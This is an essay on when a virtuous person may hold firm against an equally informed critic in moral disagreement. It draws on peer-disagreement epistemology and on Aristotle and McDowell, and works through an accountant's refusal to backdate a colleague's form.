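# Holding Firm in Moral Disagreement: When a Virtuous Person May Do It and How It Differs from Dogmatism

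## The question and the terms it needs

Moral disagreement is disagreement about what is right or wrong, rather than about the facts. It is common among honest and well-informed people, and philosophers have long argued over how it should affect the confidence of someone who thinks she has judged rightly. Writers in the tradition of Aristotle hold that good character helps a person see what a situation calls for, so she may know something an equally intelligent critic does not. Over the past two decades, epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have asked how far anyone may trust her own judgement once an equally capable person rejects it. Together, these two bodies of work raise the question of when a good person may hold to a moral judgement against such a critic, and how doing so differs from dogmatism.

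Suppose Ruth is an honest accountant. Her colleague Martin forgot to sign an approval form before the end of March and signed it a week late. The payment was proper and nobody lost money, but the firm has warned Martin before, and he will lose his job if the auditors see an April date. He asks Ruth, who has to countersign the form, to help him backdate it to 30 March. She refuses. Another colleague, Daniel, thinks her refusal is cruel. He is as clever as Ruth and knows everything she knows about the form, the auditors and Martin's two children. They discuss it for a whole evening and hear all of each other's arguments, but Ruth still thinks it would be wrong to sign a false date, and Daniel still thinks it would be wrong to refuse.

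Ruth now has three decisions to make, and they are easy to confuse. The first is what to believe, or whether hearing Daniel out should make her less sure that backdating the form would be wrong. The second is how to treat Daniel, which includes whether to keep listening to him, how much more explanation she owes him, and whether to think worse of him for his opinion. The third is what to do about the form on her desk before the auditors come on Thursday.

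Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, imagines two people on their way to an important meeting who reach a fork that isn't on their map. One goes left and the other right. Both choose reasonably, because taking neither road would be worst, yet neither has grounds to believe she picked the correct one. Similarly, Ruth might lose some confidence and still refuse to sign, because a refusal is easier to reverse than a false record. Or she might stay certain and behave badly by sneering at Daniel.

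Belief and action are not completely separate, though. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and the same literature. One is 65 per cent confident in theory A and 35 per cent in theory B; the other has the figures reversed. The treatment that suits theory A is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports his colleague's estimate just as well as his own. The patient suffers the consequences of the doctor's confidence, as Martin will suffer the consequences of Ruth's.

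### The restaurant bill

Most of the vocabulary for the question about belief comes from simpler cases, and the best known is also Christensen's. Five friends at dinner can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the whole evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other becomes just as confident that it is $45. The two have done this for years. They usually agree, and when they haven't, each has been right equally often. Tonight neither is especially tired or has had more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of this sum than usual.

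The friend is an epistemic peer, meaning someone as well placed as oneself to judge a given question correctly at a given time. Philosophers disagree over whether this requires equal evidence and equal intellectual virtues or only an equal chance of being right (Cosker-Rowland, 2017, *The epistemology of moral disagreement*). The same person may be a peer on mental arithmetic but not on history, and may stop being a peer after drinking too much.

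On a conciliatory view, a person who learns that a peer disagrees must become less confident. A mild version would let the first diner still favour $43, but less strongly. The strong version is the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. On that view she should now think $43 and $45 about equally likely, which is Christensen's own verdict. If each diner began 90 per cent sure of her own figure and gave the other's figure 5 per cent, averaging, the crudest way of giving equal weight, would leave both of them at 47.5 per cent for each figure.

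Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the equal weight view a more exact form, which does not always come to averaging:

*P*(I am right, now that we disagree) = *P*prior(I would be right | we disagree, in circumstances *C*)

The "prior" probability is the one a person would give if she set aside her reasoning about the disputed question. The circumstances include who was tired, how sure each person felt and how absurd each finds the other's answer. For the two diners, this probability is one half. Elga then considers a modest dinner where one person arrives at $28 and the other at $280. Before doing the sum, the first person would have expected that if her friend ever produced a figure that struck her as insane, the friend had probably made the mistake. So she may favour $28. If the friend finds $28 just as insane, and each has been right about equally often in past clashes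 of that kind, the probability is again one half.

On a steadfast view, one may sometimes keep full confidence when a peer disagrees. Even so, Katia Vavova (2014) reports in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* that nearly all parties to the debate accept that the diners splitting the bill should become less confident, though they disagree about why. An exception is the steadfast view that Elga calls the right-reasons view, on which what a person may believe depends on what the evidence in fact supports. If the shares really come to $43, the diner who got $43 may keep her answer, and her friend should adopt it. The difficulty is that each diner thinks the other made the mistake.

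Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) defends a view of this sort for people who have gone through the evidence thoroughly. Kelly points out that equally skilled chess players do not draw every game. So someone can think that a peer has misjudged the evidence this time without thinking the peer a worse judge in general, and Kelly thinks that people who keep their belief need assume only this.

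The dispute is largely about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliably one has judged rather than about the question itself. The printed total is evidence about what each diner owes, while the friend's answer of $45 is evidence that one may have added wrong. Christensen, in an interview with 3:16, calls it a "weird, indirect sort of evidence". Kelly grants that a peer's opinion is evidence about what the shared evidence supports, but he argues that the shared evidence still counts. After the disagreement comes to light, each party has the original evidence plus the fact that one of them believes the claim and the other denies it. If the two opinions balance, the original evidence can still favor one side. His later paper, *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly 2010), develops this idea into the "Total Evidence View", on which the reasonable response depends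 on the original and the higher-order evidence taken together.

For Ruth, the facts about the form and about Martin are evidence on the question itself, and Daniel's dissent is higher-order evidence. She is worse off in one respect than the diners, who can check the sum on a phone and have years of checked sums behind them. Ruth and Daniel have no agreed way to find out which of them is right about the form, and no checked record of who was right in past moral disagreements.

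### Virtue and practical wisdom

Aristotelians think that Ruth's honesty affects how well she judges, though the diners' honesty does not affect how well they add. They understand a virtue as a settled excellence of character that shapes what a person notices, feels, chooses and does. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines it as a state of character concerned with choice and lying in a mean between excess and defect. The principle that a person of practical wisdom would use determines this mean, which is not an arithmetical midpoint. If ten pounds of food are too much for somebody and two too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, which might be too little for Milo the wrestler and too much for a beginner. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations, and Aristotle holds that it requires good character and the ability to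 act on what one knows.

The standard of right choice refers to a kind of person, which is why disagreement is a serious problem for the theory. Ruth cannot look up the answer in a rule that Daniel also accepts. If both claim to judge as a wise person would, we cannot tell from the definition alone which of them does.

Aristotle distinguishes the virtuous person from the self-controlled, the weak-willed and the vicious. He draws these distinctions mainly for bodily pleasures, so applying them to an accountant is an analogy. A virtuous Ruth refuses to write the false date and has no wish to write it, however sorry she is for Martin. A self-controlled Ruth would like to write it but refuses; Aristotle says the self-controlled person has bad desires and is not swayed by them. A weak-willed Ruth knows that the act is bad and does it anyway, perhaps because she cannot face Martin's tears. A vicious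 Ruth falsifies the record on principle and sees nothing wrong in it. Aristotle ranks the weak-willed person above the vicious one because she still grasps the right principle.

If Ruth still thinks the false date is wrong but gives in because Daniel has worn her down, she has been weak rather than persuaded. Daniel fits none of the four descriptions comfortably. Nothing tempts him, he has no taste for fraud, and he thinks that kindness requires the signature. Any theory that ties good judgement to virtue faces a hard question about whether an honest mistake of that kind would show a fault in his character.

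### Firmness, dogmatism and vanity

Firmness is keeping a sound judgement or commitment under pressure while staying responsive to good reasons. Dogmatism is holding a belief in a way that shuts out or discounts relevant reasons against it. The two can look identical from outside, since a firm Ruth and a dogmatic Ruth would both say no on Monday and again on Wednesday. The difference would show if the reasons changed. Suppose Daniel finds an email showing that Martin did sign on 30 March and that a clerk stamped the wrong date. A firm Ruth would read the email, check it and correct the form, while a dogmatic Ruth would decide it must be a trick or not read it.

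A dogmatic person may be right, but she holds her belief in the wrong way. Firmness, by contrast, requires sound judgement, so calm resistance alone does not show that a person is firm. Aristotle's requirement that virtuous acts come from a ["firm and unchangeable character"](#) does not settle the matter either, because it concerns character, and an unchangeably honest person can still change her mind about what honesty requires in a particular case.

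Vanity is thinking oneself worthier, or a better judge, than one is. In matters of honour, Aristotle treats "empty vanity" as the excess, proper pride as the mean, and undue humility, or rating oneself too low, as the deficiency. Vanity often contributes to dogmatism, but each can occur without the other. Someone may refuse to hear objections out of fear or loyalty to a teacher while thinking little of her own abilities, and a vain man may enjoy hearing objections because he is confident that he will answer them all.

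### From Sidgwick to the present debate

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) set four conditions that an apparently self-evident moral principle must meet to deserve the highest certainty. Its terms must be clear, it must survive careful reflection, it must be consistent with other such principles, and people must not disagree about it. Truth is the same for all minds, he reasoned, so when two judgements conflict, at least one is mistaken. If someone has no more reason to suspect error in the other person's mind than in their own, comparing the two judgements reduces them "temporarily to a state of neutrality".

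Kelly quotes this passage without the word "temporarily", which makes Sidgwick sound more like a defender of the equal weight view than he was. Sidgwick goes on to say that the mind alternates between affirming the proposition and being neutral about it, which is not exactly suspense of judgement. He concludes only that this state is very different from scientific certitude. This plausibly describes Ruth on the night after the argument, sure of herself while she thinks about the false date and unsure when she thinks about Daniel. Elsewhere Sidgwick is stricter. He writes that the "natural man" will often decide without hesitation that the other side is wrong, but that a philosophic mind may do so only with independent proof that the other person is worse at seeing truths of that kind.

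Kelly took Sidgwick's remark to state the view he wanted to reject. Christensen, Elga and Feldman, all writing in 2007, took positions closer to Sidgwick's. Feldman started from a class he had taught on religion, in which believers and atheists respected one another and concluded that reasonable people can disagree. He argued instead that once peers have shared their evidence, they cannot reasonably keep opposite beliefs and also regard each other's beliefs as reasonable. He thought both sides should suspend judgement in many hard cases. This conclusion unsettled his own atheism, which he described as complacent.

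Cosker-Rowland cites surveys in which Americans split close to evenly on abortion, the death penalty and physician-assisted suicide, and in which tenured political philosophers split exactly evenly on whether justice requires equality. If even a fair number of those people are one's peers, this reasoning requires giving up a great many moral convictions. Elga named this worry "spinelessness" and defended the equal weight view against it. He replies that moral questions are so entangled with one another that one seldom has grounds for counting an opponent as a peer. Ben Sherman's *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness* (2015) proposes an "Earn-a-Spine" view for cases where one cannot tell whether an opponent is a peer. On this view, people may sometimes stay confident if they find justifiable reasons to think their opponents less credible. Vavova accepts that conciliatory views require agnosticism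 about some hard moral questions, and thinks this is right where our evidence is poor or our biases are strong.

Kelly supports the charge of cowardice by imagining that he gives a talk on his thesis and every questioner thinks it clearly false. Nobody offers a compelling argument, but he feels more and more alone and eventually abandons the thesis. He writes that, from his present perspective, this would be a "craven" surrender to psychological pressure. Ruth would be open to the same charge if she signed the form merely because Daniel, whom she respects, kept disagreeing, since she would then be honest only until someone clever objected.

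But holding firm can look stubborn or arrogant, and that charge is just as serious. When a person grants that her opponent has an insight as forceful as her own, but keeps her belief because her own insight supports it, Feldman sees little more than "tenacity and stubbornness". If Ruth remains sure, she has to suppose that she has seen something about the false date that Daniel has missed, though he has all the same facts. Daniel can call that arrogant, and she cannot answer him just by saying how clear the matter seems to her, because it would seem just as clear if she were vain.

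## Why Aristotelians say the good person knows what others miss

Daniel has every fact that Ruth has, so if she is right, she has made better use of the same facts. Aristotle thought this could happen because character affects how things strike us, and a good character makes a person better able to tell what is worth doing. His explanation is scattered through the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which scholars cite by the page, column and line of a nineteenth-century Greek edition, so 1113a29 means page 1113, left-hand column, line 29.

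### The good person as the measure

In Book 3, chapter 4, Aristotle asks whether people wish for what is good or for what seems good to them. The first answer implies that someone who chooses badly did not wish for the thing he pursued. The second implies that nothing is by nature an object of wish, because contrary things seem good to different people. To avoid both results, Aristotle says that the good is what we wish for "in truth", while each person wishes for what seems good to him, and that for the good person the two coincide. He draws an analogy with food, since what is wholesome for people in good condition is really wholesome, although the sick may need something else. The good person likewise "discerns each thing correctly" and is "as it were, the norm and measure of things" (1113a22–33).

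*Book 10* extends the idea to pleasure. Food that tastes sweet to a healthy person may not taste sweet to someone with a fever, and likewise what is really pleasant is what the good person enjoys. Aristotle is not surprised if other people enjoy things that repel her, since people can be "ruined and spoiled" in many ways (1176a10–22). Disagreement alone, then, does not show that there is no truth or that both sides are equally well placed to find it.

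But "measure" can mean two things. The good person might detect what is right, as a thermometer detects the temperature of a room without determining it. Or her judgement might determine what is right, as a metal bar in Paris once determined the length of a metre.

Aristotle mostly writes as if the good person detects what is right rather than making it right, since he describes the good person as "seeing the truth in each case". His comparisons are less clear. Perhaps being sweet just is tasting sweet to a healthy person, in which case the healthy palate does more than detect sweetness. Some contemporary virtue ethicists say that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would do it in the circumstances. This doesn't settle the question, because it would be true whether she always spotted the right act or her choosing it made it right.

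The difference matters when someone objects. If Ruth were virtuous and her judgement made it right to refuse, Daniel could never correct her, because she could not be wrong. If two virtuous people disagreed about signing the form, signing it would be both right and wrong. And when Martin asked Ruth why she would not sign, she would have to cite her own judgement, whereas her actual reason is that the date is false. On the detection reading, she can answer him by pointing to the false date, and Daniel can point out something about the form that she has overlooked. Anyone who wants to defend firmness without defending dogmatism should therefore prefer the detection reading.

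### How character gets into judgement

Aristotle thinks bad character distorts judgements about what to do, but not every kind of judgement. In Book 6, chapter 5, he remarks that pleasure and pain do not distort anyone's judgement about the angles of a triangle. They distort judgements about what to do because these start from a goal, and a person ruined by pleasure or pain no longer sees that he should choose and act for the sake of that goal. He concludes that vice destroys the starting point of action (1140b11–20). He also derives the Greek word for temperance, *sophrosune*, from the idea of preserving practical wisdom.

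In Book 6, chapter 12, Aristotle explains why cleverness cannot make up the loss. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, so a swindler can be very clever. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also the right goal, and Aristotle says that this "eye of the soul" develops fully only with the help of virtue. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best, and only the good person can see what that is, because wickedness misleads us about such starting points (1144a23–37). Daniel may therefore be as clever as Ruth without being as wise.

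This fits a swindler better than it fits Daniel. He has not lost sight of the goal, since he wants the firm's books to be honest and Martin to keep his job. He and Ruth disagree about which of these should decide what happens to one form. To explain how he could go wrong, Aristotelians have to show not only that vice blinds people but also that good character helps people who are already decent see more clearly.

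Aristotle's account of moral training partly explains why the good person knows what others miss. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that we can see and hear before we use our eyes and ears, but we acquire the virtues by exercising them, as people become builders by building (1103a26–b2). Upbringing matters for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he addresses people who have already learned to enjoy acting justly and generously, and who can then ask what makes such acts worthwhile. Practical wisdom takes practice at seeing what each occasion calls for, in addition to learning general rules.

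In chapter 11 of Book 6, Aristotle says that practical judgement deals with particular facts, which we grasp by a kind of perception. He concludes that we should attend to the undemonstrated sayings of people who are experienced, old or practically wise "no less than to demonstrations", because experience has given them an eye (1143b11–14). If Ruth has dealt with hundreds of late forms, Daniel should give some weight to her sense that this one is not a harmless exception, even if she cannot prove it. But Aristotle is advising listeners here, not telling experienced people that they may ignore arguments. A retired auditor who thought Ruth was being priggish would also deserve a hearing.

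### McDowell on kindness

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, developed this picture into an argument that virtue is a form of knowledge, using kindness as his example. He opposed the assumption that ethics should first work out principles of right conduct and then explain virtue as a disposition to follow them.

We can rely on a kind person to behave kindly when the situation requires it. She acts because the situation requires it, not from blind instinct, as a lioness defends her cubs, so she must be aware of the requirement. She therefore has a reliable sensitivity to such requirements, and a reliable sensitivity gives her knowledge. McDowell calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". She doesn't need a word for kindness, as long as she thinks of her act as "the thing to do".

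So far, this shows only that kindness involves knowledge, but McDowell goes further and identifies the two. If someone visits a sick neighbour partly for her own reputation, the visit does not show kindness, because someone who acts kindly does so only because the situation requires it. Her sensitivity to that requirement then fully explains what she does. Since a virtue is whatever state explains virtuous acts, kindness is that sensitivity. McDowell presents this argument as preliminary and admits in a note that it has a gap, since two people might have the same reason and only one might act on it.

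McDowell next argues that nobody can fully possess one virtue without the others. Suppose a plan will upset one person, but what matters morally is somebody else's right. Someone who responded only to feelings would get this case wrong. If kindness is to lead only to right conduct, a kind person must also be able to recognise rights and tell when they should prevail, and that ability belongs to fairness. Since situations can combine the concerns of any of the virtues, he concludes that the virtues are one complex sensitivity to which we give different names.

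In Book 6, chapter 13, Aristotle similarly distinguishes virtue in the strict sense from the natural good qualities that even children and animals have. Without understanding, these qualities can do harm, much as a strong body without sight stumbles badly. A person can have one natural virtue and lack another, but anyone with practical wisdom has all the strict virtues (1144b1–1145a2).

Aristotelians can therefore say that Daniel's sympathy for Martin, though real, is not yet kindness in the strict sense if honesty is what counts here, because it favours a false date. But the same doctrine makes it harder for Ruth to claim authority. Her honesty alone does not qualify her to judge, because she would also need to be kind, and Daniel's complaint is that she is not.

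McDowell's most distinctive claim is that a virtuous person's view of a situation silences competing reasons. When courage requires her to face a danger, she sees the danger as no reason to run away in that situation, rather than as a reason that is outweighed. She can still care about her own survival. In the same way, an honest Ruth could care a great deal about Martin's job without seeing it as any reason to write a false date.

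McDowell's view is less drastic than it sounds, because he describes two stages. At the first, the virtuous person takes in all the facts that might matter, and her idea of how to live makes one of them stand out. Someone who skips a good party because a friend is in trouble has seen the friend's trouble as the fact that counts. Similarly, how grave a danger is, compared with what is at stake, affects whether courage requires facing it. At the second stage, once she sees that courage requires her to face the danger, it is no reason at all to hold back. Ruth can therefore think hard about what dismissal would do to Martin's children before she concludes that she must refuse. If she had never considered them, she would not be showing the kind of virtue McDowell describes.

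McDowell also uses this claim to answer a problem he admitted earlier. If a weak-willed person could see exactly what the virtuous person sees and still act badly, virtue would require more than seeing. McDowell replies, following Aristotle, that the weak-willed person sees it only "in a way", because a contrary desire clouds her view. He says the same of the self-controlled person, even though she does the right thing. If she has to struggle against the thought of running away, the danger still strikes her as a reason to run, so she does not fully share the courageous person's view. He offers this only to show that we should not dismiss out of hand the idea that virtue is knowledge.

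Shirvanian (2026) reads Aristotle differently, arguing in the doctoral dissertation *Aristotelian Practical and Theoretical Dispositions* that the weak-willed person's rational dispositions largely match those of the virtuous person. But she lacks a further disposition, not to be affected by inappropriate pleasures of food, drink and sex. Weakness about honour or money is different, in his view, because it shows a fault in the rational dispositions. If he is right, a man who drinks too much out of weakness may see what honesty requires as well as anyone, and Ruth could not dismiss his opinion just because of his drinking. McDowell's account makes it easier to discount people who struggle to be good, which is a reason to be cautious about using it in an argument.

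### The argument for holding firm

McDowell's subject was not disagreement, and neither he nor Aristotle sets out a formal argument about it. But an argument can be built from what they say:

1. Some situations require a particular act, whatever the people in them happen to think.
2. Recognising such a requirement takes a sensitivity that comes with good character, and intelligence and information cannot replace it.
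3. A virtuous person has this sensitivity, so when a situation requires something of her, she can know what it is.
4. Someone just as intelligent and well informed may lack the sensitivity, and may deny the requirement because he does not see it.
5. A person who knows what a situation requires need not give up her judgement because someone who cannot see the requirement denies it.
6. So, when such a critic disagrees with her, the virtuous person may hold firm.

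The argument depends most on premise 2. In the restaurant case, the diner who correctly works out that each person owes $43 has also used a reliable ability and got the right answer. Yet nearly everyone thinks she should become less sure, because her friend adds as well as she does. Premise 5 avoids this result only because the critic cannot see what the virtuous person sees, and premise 2 makes that difference possible between equally intelligent people with the same facts. Without premise 2, Daniel is in the same position as the friend who got $45.

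A weak version of premise 2 is easy to accept, since greed, fear and drink damage people's judgement about what to do. The argument needs a stronger version, that even a sober and generous man can miss a requirement because his character falls short. Everyday experience partly supports this. One dinner guest may notice that a joke has hurt somebody while another, equally bright, misses it. But the hurt is a fact about somebody's feelings, and the second guest will usually accept it when told. Ruth and Daniel already agree on the facts and disagree about what those facts require.

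For that reason, some philosophers say that Ruth and Daniel know the same things but care about them differently. They think that calling her concern for true records "perception" only projects what she wants onto the world. McDowell replies that nobody can separate the virtuous person's view into a neutral fact plus an attitude, because we cannot say what the attitude is without relying on her way of seeing particular cases, which no set of rules captures. A critic could accept this and still say that such "perceptions" depend on human emotions, so we cannot learn from them how things are independently of us. McDowell suspects that this objection comes from a misguided reverence for science, but he says that he cannot tackle it properly in the article. Premises 1 and 2 therefore depend on a dispute that he leaves unfinished.

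Premise 3 is safer because McDowell starts from virtues as states "whose possessor arrives at right answers" to certain questions about how to behave, which makes it close to true by definition that the virtuous person gets things right. But if Ruth is wrong about the form, she fell short of virtue on this occasion, however honest she has been all her life. She therefore cannot use the premise to show that she is right about Martin, because she would first have to establish that she is virtuous here, and that depends partly on whether she is right about him.

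### What it is that stays firm

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which of several things the virtuous person may hold firm to.

In *Book 2*, chapter 4, Aristotle says that a person acting virtuously must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a "firm and unchangeable" state of character (1105a30–33). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* translates his phrase as "in a stable equilibrium" and compares the virtuous soul to a toy that pops back upright when a child knocks it over. On this reading, the phrase has nothing to do with rigidly following rules or precedent.

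A commitment covers less than a person's whole character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue as going "all the way down" in a person, unlike a habit such as drinking tea, and as including wholehearted acceptance of certain considerations as reasons. Ruth is committed in this way to treating a record's falsity as a reason not to sign it. Her verdict covers even less, since it concerns only this form and this date.

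Ruth's verdict can change while her commitment and character stay the same. An email proving that a clerk had stamped the wrong date would change it, because 30 March would then be the true date. Ruth might also change her mind without learning any new fact. Daniel could ask why she has never thought of giving the April date and attaching a note explaining that the payment was proper. If she had assumed such a note would be special pleading, she might now see that it would be honest and kind. She would still think it wrong to backdate the form, but she would no longer think that refusing was all she should do.

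Commitments can change too, although usually more slowly. Perhaps Ruth once thought that honesty forbids only false statements, but now thinks it also forbids keeping quiet while an auditor misreads a true one. She may have changed her idea of honesty or discovered what it had required all along. McDowell says in a note that the line between these is not sharp.

McDowell expects a virtuous person to find the right answer where one exists, but he does not claim that every case has one. He allows that sometimes people can only make the best of a bad job. If Martin's form were a case with no right answer, Ruth could reasonably refuse to sign it but would have no grounds for saying that Daniel was mistaken. Even where there is an answer, McDowell does not expect it always to be obvious. He thinks that moral reality is "immensely difficult to see clearly", and that people who know how selfish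 fantasy distorts their vision will not be inclined to feel confident that they are right.

So the account gives the most support to keeping an honest character, and a good deal to keeping commitments that have survived long practice. It gives the least support to holding firm on a verdict about a new or difficult case, where a virtuous person has most reason to wonder whether she has seen clearly. Aristotle does not ask for unshakeable verdicts, and elsewhere he criticises stubborn people.

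### How a moral perception could turn out wrong

Aristotelians rely on comparisons with skill and perception, two areas where people regularly discover their mistakes. In *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, Nagase (2026) explains McDowell's view of practical reason with the example of an expert chess player. Once she is trying to checkmate her opponent, the position of the pieces determines which moves will work, whatever she would prefer. If she misreads the board, she is likely to lose. Likewise, someone who misjudges the colour of a coat under shop lights can carry it to the door and look again.

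Virtue has no check as simple as losing the game. Aristotle says in *Book 2* that the products of a skill have their goodness in themselves, whereas a just act must also come from the right state of the person. A builder's client can inspect the wall, but the unsigned form looks the same whether Ruth refused from wisdom or from priggishness. Consequences also do not settle whether she was right to refuse. If auditors caught a false date, that would show that signing was risky, but if nobody noticed it, signing could still have been wrong.

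Nagase offers a better model. On his account, people learn to perceive better by attending to how the features of a situation bear on one another. They need not reflect each time they look, because they do the critical work when they acquire and maintain the ability. Similarly, Ruth need not justify every moral impression as it comes, but she can examine the ability that produces them. She can ask whether she would refuse a colleague she liked better than Martin, or whether she countersigned something similar for a senior partner last year. Since Aristotle thinks that most people go wrong by mistaking the pleasant for the good (1113a33–b2), she can also ask whether she enjoys being the strict one. She can reconsider the matter when she is less tired, and she can consult people with the kind of experience Aristotle recommends.

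These checks are useful, but each relies on moral judgement at some point. Ruth has to decide which cases are really similar and whose experience is worth consulting. A doctor can establish that a patient has a fever without settling whether the pudding is sweet, but much of the evidence that someone judges badly consists of other moral judgements, which may be just as disputable. We can sometimes find out that a man took a bribe or was drunk without first deciding whether his opinion was right. So the checks are good at catching crude distortions, but much less good at showing which of two sober, well-meaning people has misjudged a form.

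McDowell denies that knowledge needs a guarantee from outside the practice in question. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, someone adds 2 correctly as far as 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing in his earlier answers ruled this out. We trust one another to continue correctly because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and we have no further proof beyond that. McDowell thinks that if arithmetic doesn't need an external guarantee, ethics doesn't either.

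This is a good reply to anyone who says Ruth cannot know that she should refuse unless she can prove it to an outsider, but it does not help her find out whether she or Daniel has gone wrong. McDowell grants that ethics differs from mathematics, which has no hard cases of this sort. In ethics, people share only some of the responses on which agreement depends. Everybody else in the class can tell the pupil who writes 1004 that he has made a mistake, whereas Ruth and Daniel could each find decent, experienced colleagues to say that the other is mistaken.

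## Judging whether the person who disagrees is an equal

Ruth should be more troubled by Daniel's disagreement the better he is at judging questions like this one. If he is her epistemic peer, she faces the same problem as the two diners. If he is a somewhat worse judge, his opinion still counts, but less. So she needs to know what makes someone a peer, and whether character matters.

### Two definitions of a peer

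Kelly counts two people as peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He adds that people can have these virtues in one field and lack them in another, as when someone judges other people's work objectively but not her own. The two need not be exactly equal. We say that two people are the same height without measuring to the millimetre, and Kelly thinks we usually compare people's intelligence just as loosely.

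Elga counts a friend as a peer on a question if he thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed about it, regardless of how they reach their answers. His approach also covers people who are better or worse judges than oneself. Suppose you know that your friend reasons badly in the heat, and you expect her to be the mistaken one in 80 per cent of your hot-weather disagreements. On his view, when you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is wrong.

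The two definitions usually classify the same people as peers, but not always. Cosker-Rowland imagines a professional mathematician, Alex, working out 4 × 12 alongside someone with ordinary abilities. Alex has more of the relevant intellectual virtues, so on Kelly's definition the two are not peers. But both are equally likely to get the answer right, and it seems odd to call Alex a superior on that problem. Cosker-Rowland therefore prefers to define peers by their likelihood of being right.

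Two people can also be peers in skill without being equally likely to be right. In *The Argument from Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, Love (2018) describes two scientists, Claire and Iva, who are identical in intelligence, practical reasoning and technical ability. Claire is more likely to be right because she interprets her data through a correct theory, while Iva uses a mistaken one. Love suspects that many moral disputes resemble theirs. Two colleagues may argue about euthanasia with equal skill, although one believes that a creator made us for purposes we did not choose and the other believes that our lives have only the purposes we give them.

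An Aristotelian has good reason to adopt Elga's definition, because it leaves open what makes a person likely to be right. Daniel could match Ruth in intelligence and information and still be less reliable about forms like Martin's. But Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, points out that nobody can sense directly how likely another person is to be right. Telling someone without explanation that he seems less likely to be correct "invites dogmatism". Ruth has to base her estimate on evidence such as what Daniel knows, how carefully he thinks or how he has judged similar cases. Cosker-Rowland accepts this too. So the likelihood of being right defines a peer, and the qualities on Kelly's list are part of the evidence for it.

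Betts discusses a longer list by the philosopher Bryan Frances, which includes the time each person has spent on the question, their background knowledge, and the conditions they worked in, such as a noisy room. Frances allows a strength in one respect to make up for a weakness in another, so Daniel could know less than Ruth about auditing and still be her peer because he reasons better. Betts worries that the more qualities people have to compare, the more easily they will find a difference, until hardly anyone has a peer.

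That would make it too easy for Ruth to dismiss Daniel. The philosopher Nathan King agrees that exact peers are rare but does not think this removes the problem. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* reports that he proposes that philosophers consider a broader principle. Under this principle, a person should lose confidence if she has no reason to think her overall position makes her more likely to be right than the dissenter. Ruth could not then keep her full confidence merely because Daniel had slept badly or read one fewer page of the audit manual. She would need a reason to think the difference favoured her on this question.

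### Does virtue make someone a better judge?

Kelly took the term "epistemic peer" from Gary Gutting, whose own list of qualities included honesty. Gutting called these qualities *epistemic* virtues, and honesty plausibly counts as one, since a person who hides awkward facts from herself will reason badly about anything. Aristotelians make the stronger claim that being honest, kind and fair to other people makes someone a better judge of what to do.

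An extreme case suggests that intelligence and information are not enough to make someone an equal on moral questions. Cosker-Rowland reports that Kieran Setiya imagines a community of people who are as intelligent as we are and share all our non-moral beliefs, but who think that people should brutally kill the innocent for the pleasure of the many. Setiya concludes that conciliatory views must be wrong about morality, because they would require us to reconsider whether such killing is wrong. Cosker-Rowland replies that we have no reason to think these people are our moral peers. Their agreement with us about non-moral facts doesn't show that they are good moral judges, just as skill at mental arithmetic doesn't show that someone is good at physics.

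This reply is persuasive, but it does not show that the missing quality is virtue. One could distrust the moral judgement of the community Setiya describes because its other moral beliefs are so horrific, without relying on any theory of how character affects judgement.

Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, argues more directly that a person's moral intuitions are only as reliable as the person is virtuous. Experiments in many fields have found that the judgements people make without deliberating become more reliable as they gain expertise, and Arridge sees no good reason to treat morality as an exception. Moral experts have both moral understanding and the ability to act on it, and anyone with both is virtuous. Studying ethics doesn't make someone good, just as reviewing restaurants doesn't make someone a good chef, so on this view moral philosophers' intuitions get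 no extra weight.

The step from other fields to morality is the weakest part of this argument. Researchers can identify expert chess players by the games they win and then test their snap judgements. Moral experts have no such record, so nobody can test them in quite the same way. Arridge's account of expertise also combines moral understanding with moral conduct, but somebody might understand very well what honesty requires and regularly fail to do it. If understanding alone makes people reliable, such a person could be as good a judge as Ruth.

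Virtue should therefore count as evidence that someone judges well, particularly on questions where the corresponding vice would mislead them. A man's greed gives us much more reason to distrust his opinion about his own expenses than his opinion about how to break bad news to a widow.

Ruth can also compare Daniel's moral judgements with her own on other subjects. Cosker-Rowland argues that when two people agree about a great many moral matters and respect each other's moral thinking, they have positive reason to consider each other approximate peers on an issue where they differ. People who disagree about the moral status of animals are often in this position. Ruth and Daniel may have agreed for years about bribes, bullying managers and unfair dismissals, which supports treating him as a peer on the form. However, their agreement directly shows only that they judge alike, which they would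 also do if they shared a blind spot.

According to Cosker-Rowland, Sherman holds that we should not treat people as peers if we have reason to think that their beliefs are dogmatic, reflect the status quo and result from other biases, provided we have no such reason to suspect our own. Cosker-Rowland objects that people on the right side of an issue can be dogmatic too, and that a belief is not faulty merely because it fits the status quo. Otherwise egoists would gain credibility just by being unconventional. Sherman's proviso is still useful to Ruth, who must check her own feelings before she discounts Daniel for liking Martin.

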